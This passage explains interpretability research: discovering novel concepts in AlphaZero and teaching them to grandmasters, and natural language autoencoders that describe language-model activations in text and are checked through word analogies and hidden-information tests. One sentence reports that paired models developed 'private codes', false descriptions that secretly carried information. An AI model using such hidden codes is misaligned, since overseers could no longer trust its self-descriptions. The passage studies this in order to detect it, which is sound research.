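Chess also offers a way to test a machine concept without naming it. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in its network and found many. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't have:

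1. Take a position and compare the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with a worse line it considered.
2. Find a vector v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, for which v·z is higher along the preferred line than along the worse one, where z is the network's activation. (For plans that avoid something, v·z should be lower.)
3. Keep the vector only if examples of it help another AI program to play similar positions better.
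4. Keep it only if it contains information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.
5. Find other positions that fit the vector, and use them as puzzles.

In one puzzle, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and keep attacking the king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 in order to move its pieces to the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, but say that any label would oversimplify it.

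Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve such puzzles by themselves. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying the solutions than before.

The grandmasters had to apply the concept to positions they hadn't seen, much as a probe has to classify new examples. Nobody had to agree on a name for it. This test is stricter than requiring a plausible description, because a grandmaster who has misunderstood the concept should choose the wrong moves.

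But with only four players, the improvement might have come from practice, easier puzzles in the second round, or studying strong play of any kind. A better control would teach some players one concept and test them on another. If they improved just as much, they would have learned something general about AlphaZero's style. A grandmaster can also find a good move by calculation, without using the concept.

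The filter for novelty is also indirect. It relies on AlphaZero's games producing activations that, in some layers, vary in more independent directions than those from human games. This makes new concepts likely, but it doesn't prove that people lack any particular one. Schut and colleagues say that many of the concepts combine familiar ideas in unusual ways.

Researchers could adapt the method to code models by taking a CodeBERT cluster that matched no syntax label and showing programmers some of its tokens in context, without a description. The programmers would then pick which of several new tokens belong with them. If they improved with practice, and improved more than they did on random groups of tokens, the cluster would have a pattern that people can learn, whether or not anyone can name it.

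### Describing activations in English

A method from 2026 avoids fixed features and has a language model describe each activation in a short text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A "verbalizer" receives an activation and writes a description. A "reconstructor" receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The better the match, the higher the reward:

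reward = −2(1 − cosine similarity)

A perfect match scores 0, and a perpendicular vector scores −2. Researchers judge how much a description preserves by comparing the error with the normal variation in activations. A cosine similarity of 0.9 gives an error of 0.2. If the normal variation is 0.8, the description preserves 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%, of that variation.

Training begins with Claude's summaries of the preceding text, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes, so it draws on human categories from the start. Later training rewards only the match between activations, so the words can lose their usual meanings. In artificial tasks with known answers, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that the two models developed private codes, which are false statements that the reconstructor used to rebuild the activation. A private code is a new word in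 Hewitt and colleagues' sense, but one that people haven't been taught.

On ordinary text, it is harder to tell whether a description is false. If the verbalizer describes a baking recipe as a text about dogs, it is probably wrong, but *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that we can't rule out that the network was processing something related to dogs. The best checks therefore use activations whose content the researchers know or control.

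Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used word analogies. For example, they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and checked whether the description of the result contained "queen". Across about 30,000 such combinations and four models, the expected word appeared in 80–87% of descriptions, and the subtracted word almost never did. Even when the added word alone never produced the expected answer, the combination produced it 77–82% of the time. The descriptions therefore depend on the activation and aren't guesses based on one of the words.

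Another check looks for information that the model doesn't state when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by native speakers of nine languages. It compares how well Qwen3-8B identifies the writer's native language from the essay itself and from descriptions of its own activations. If the model does better with the descriptions, they have revealed information that asking it about the essay does not.

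The reconstructor also lets researchers test whether the model uses such information. They could change one word in a description, such as the writer's native language, rebuild the activation, and substitute it for the original in the model. As a control, they would substitute an activation rebuilt from the unchanged description. If only the edited version changed the model's output in the expected way, the model would be using what the word describes.
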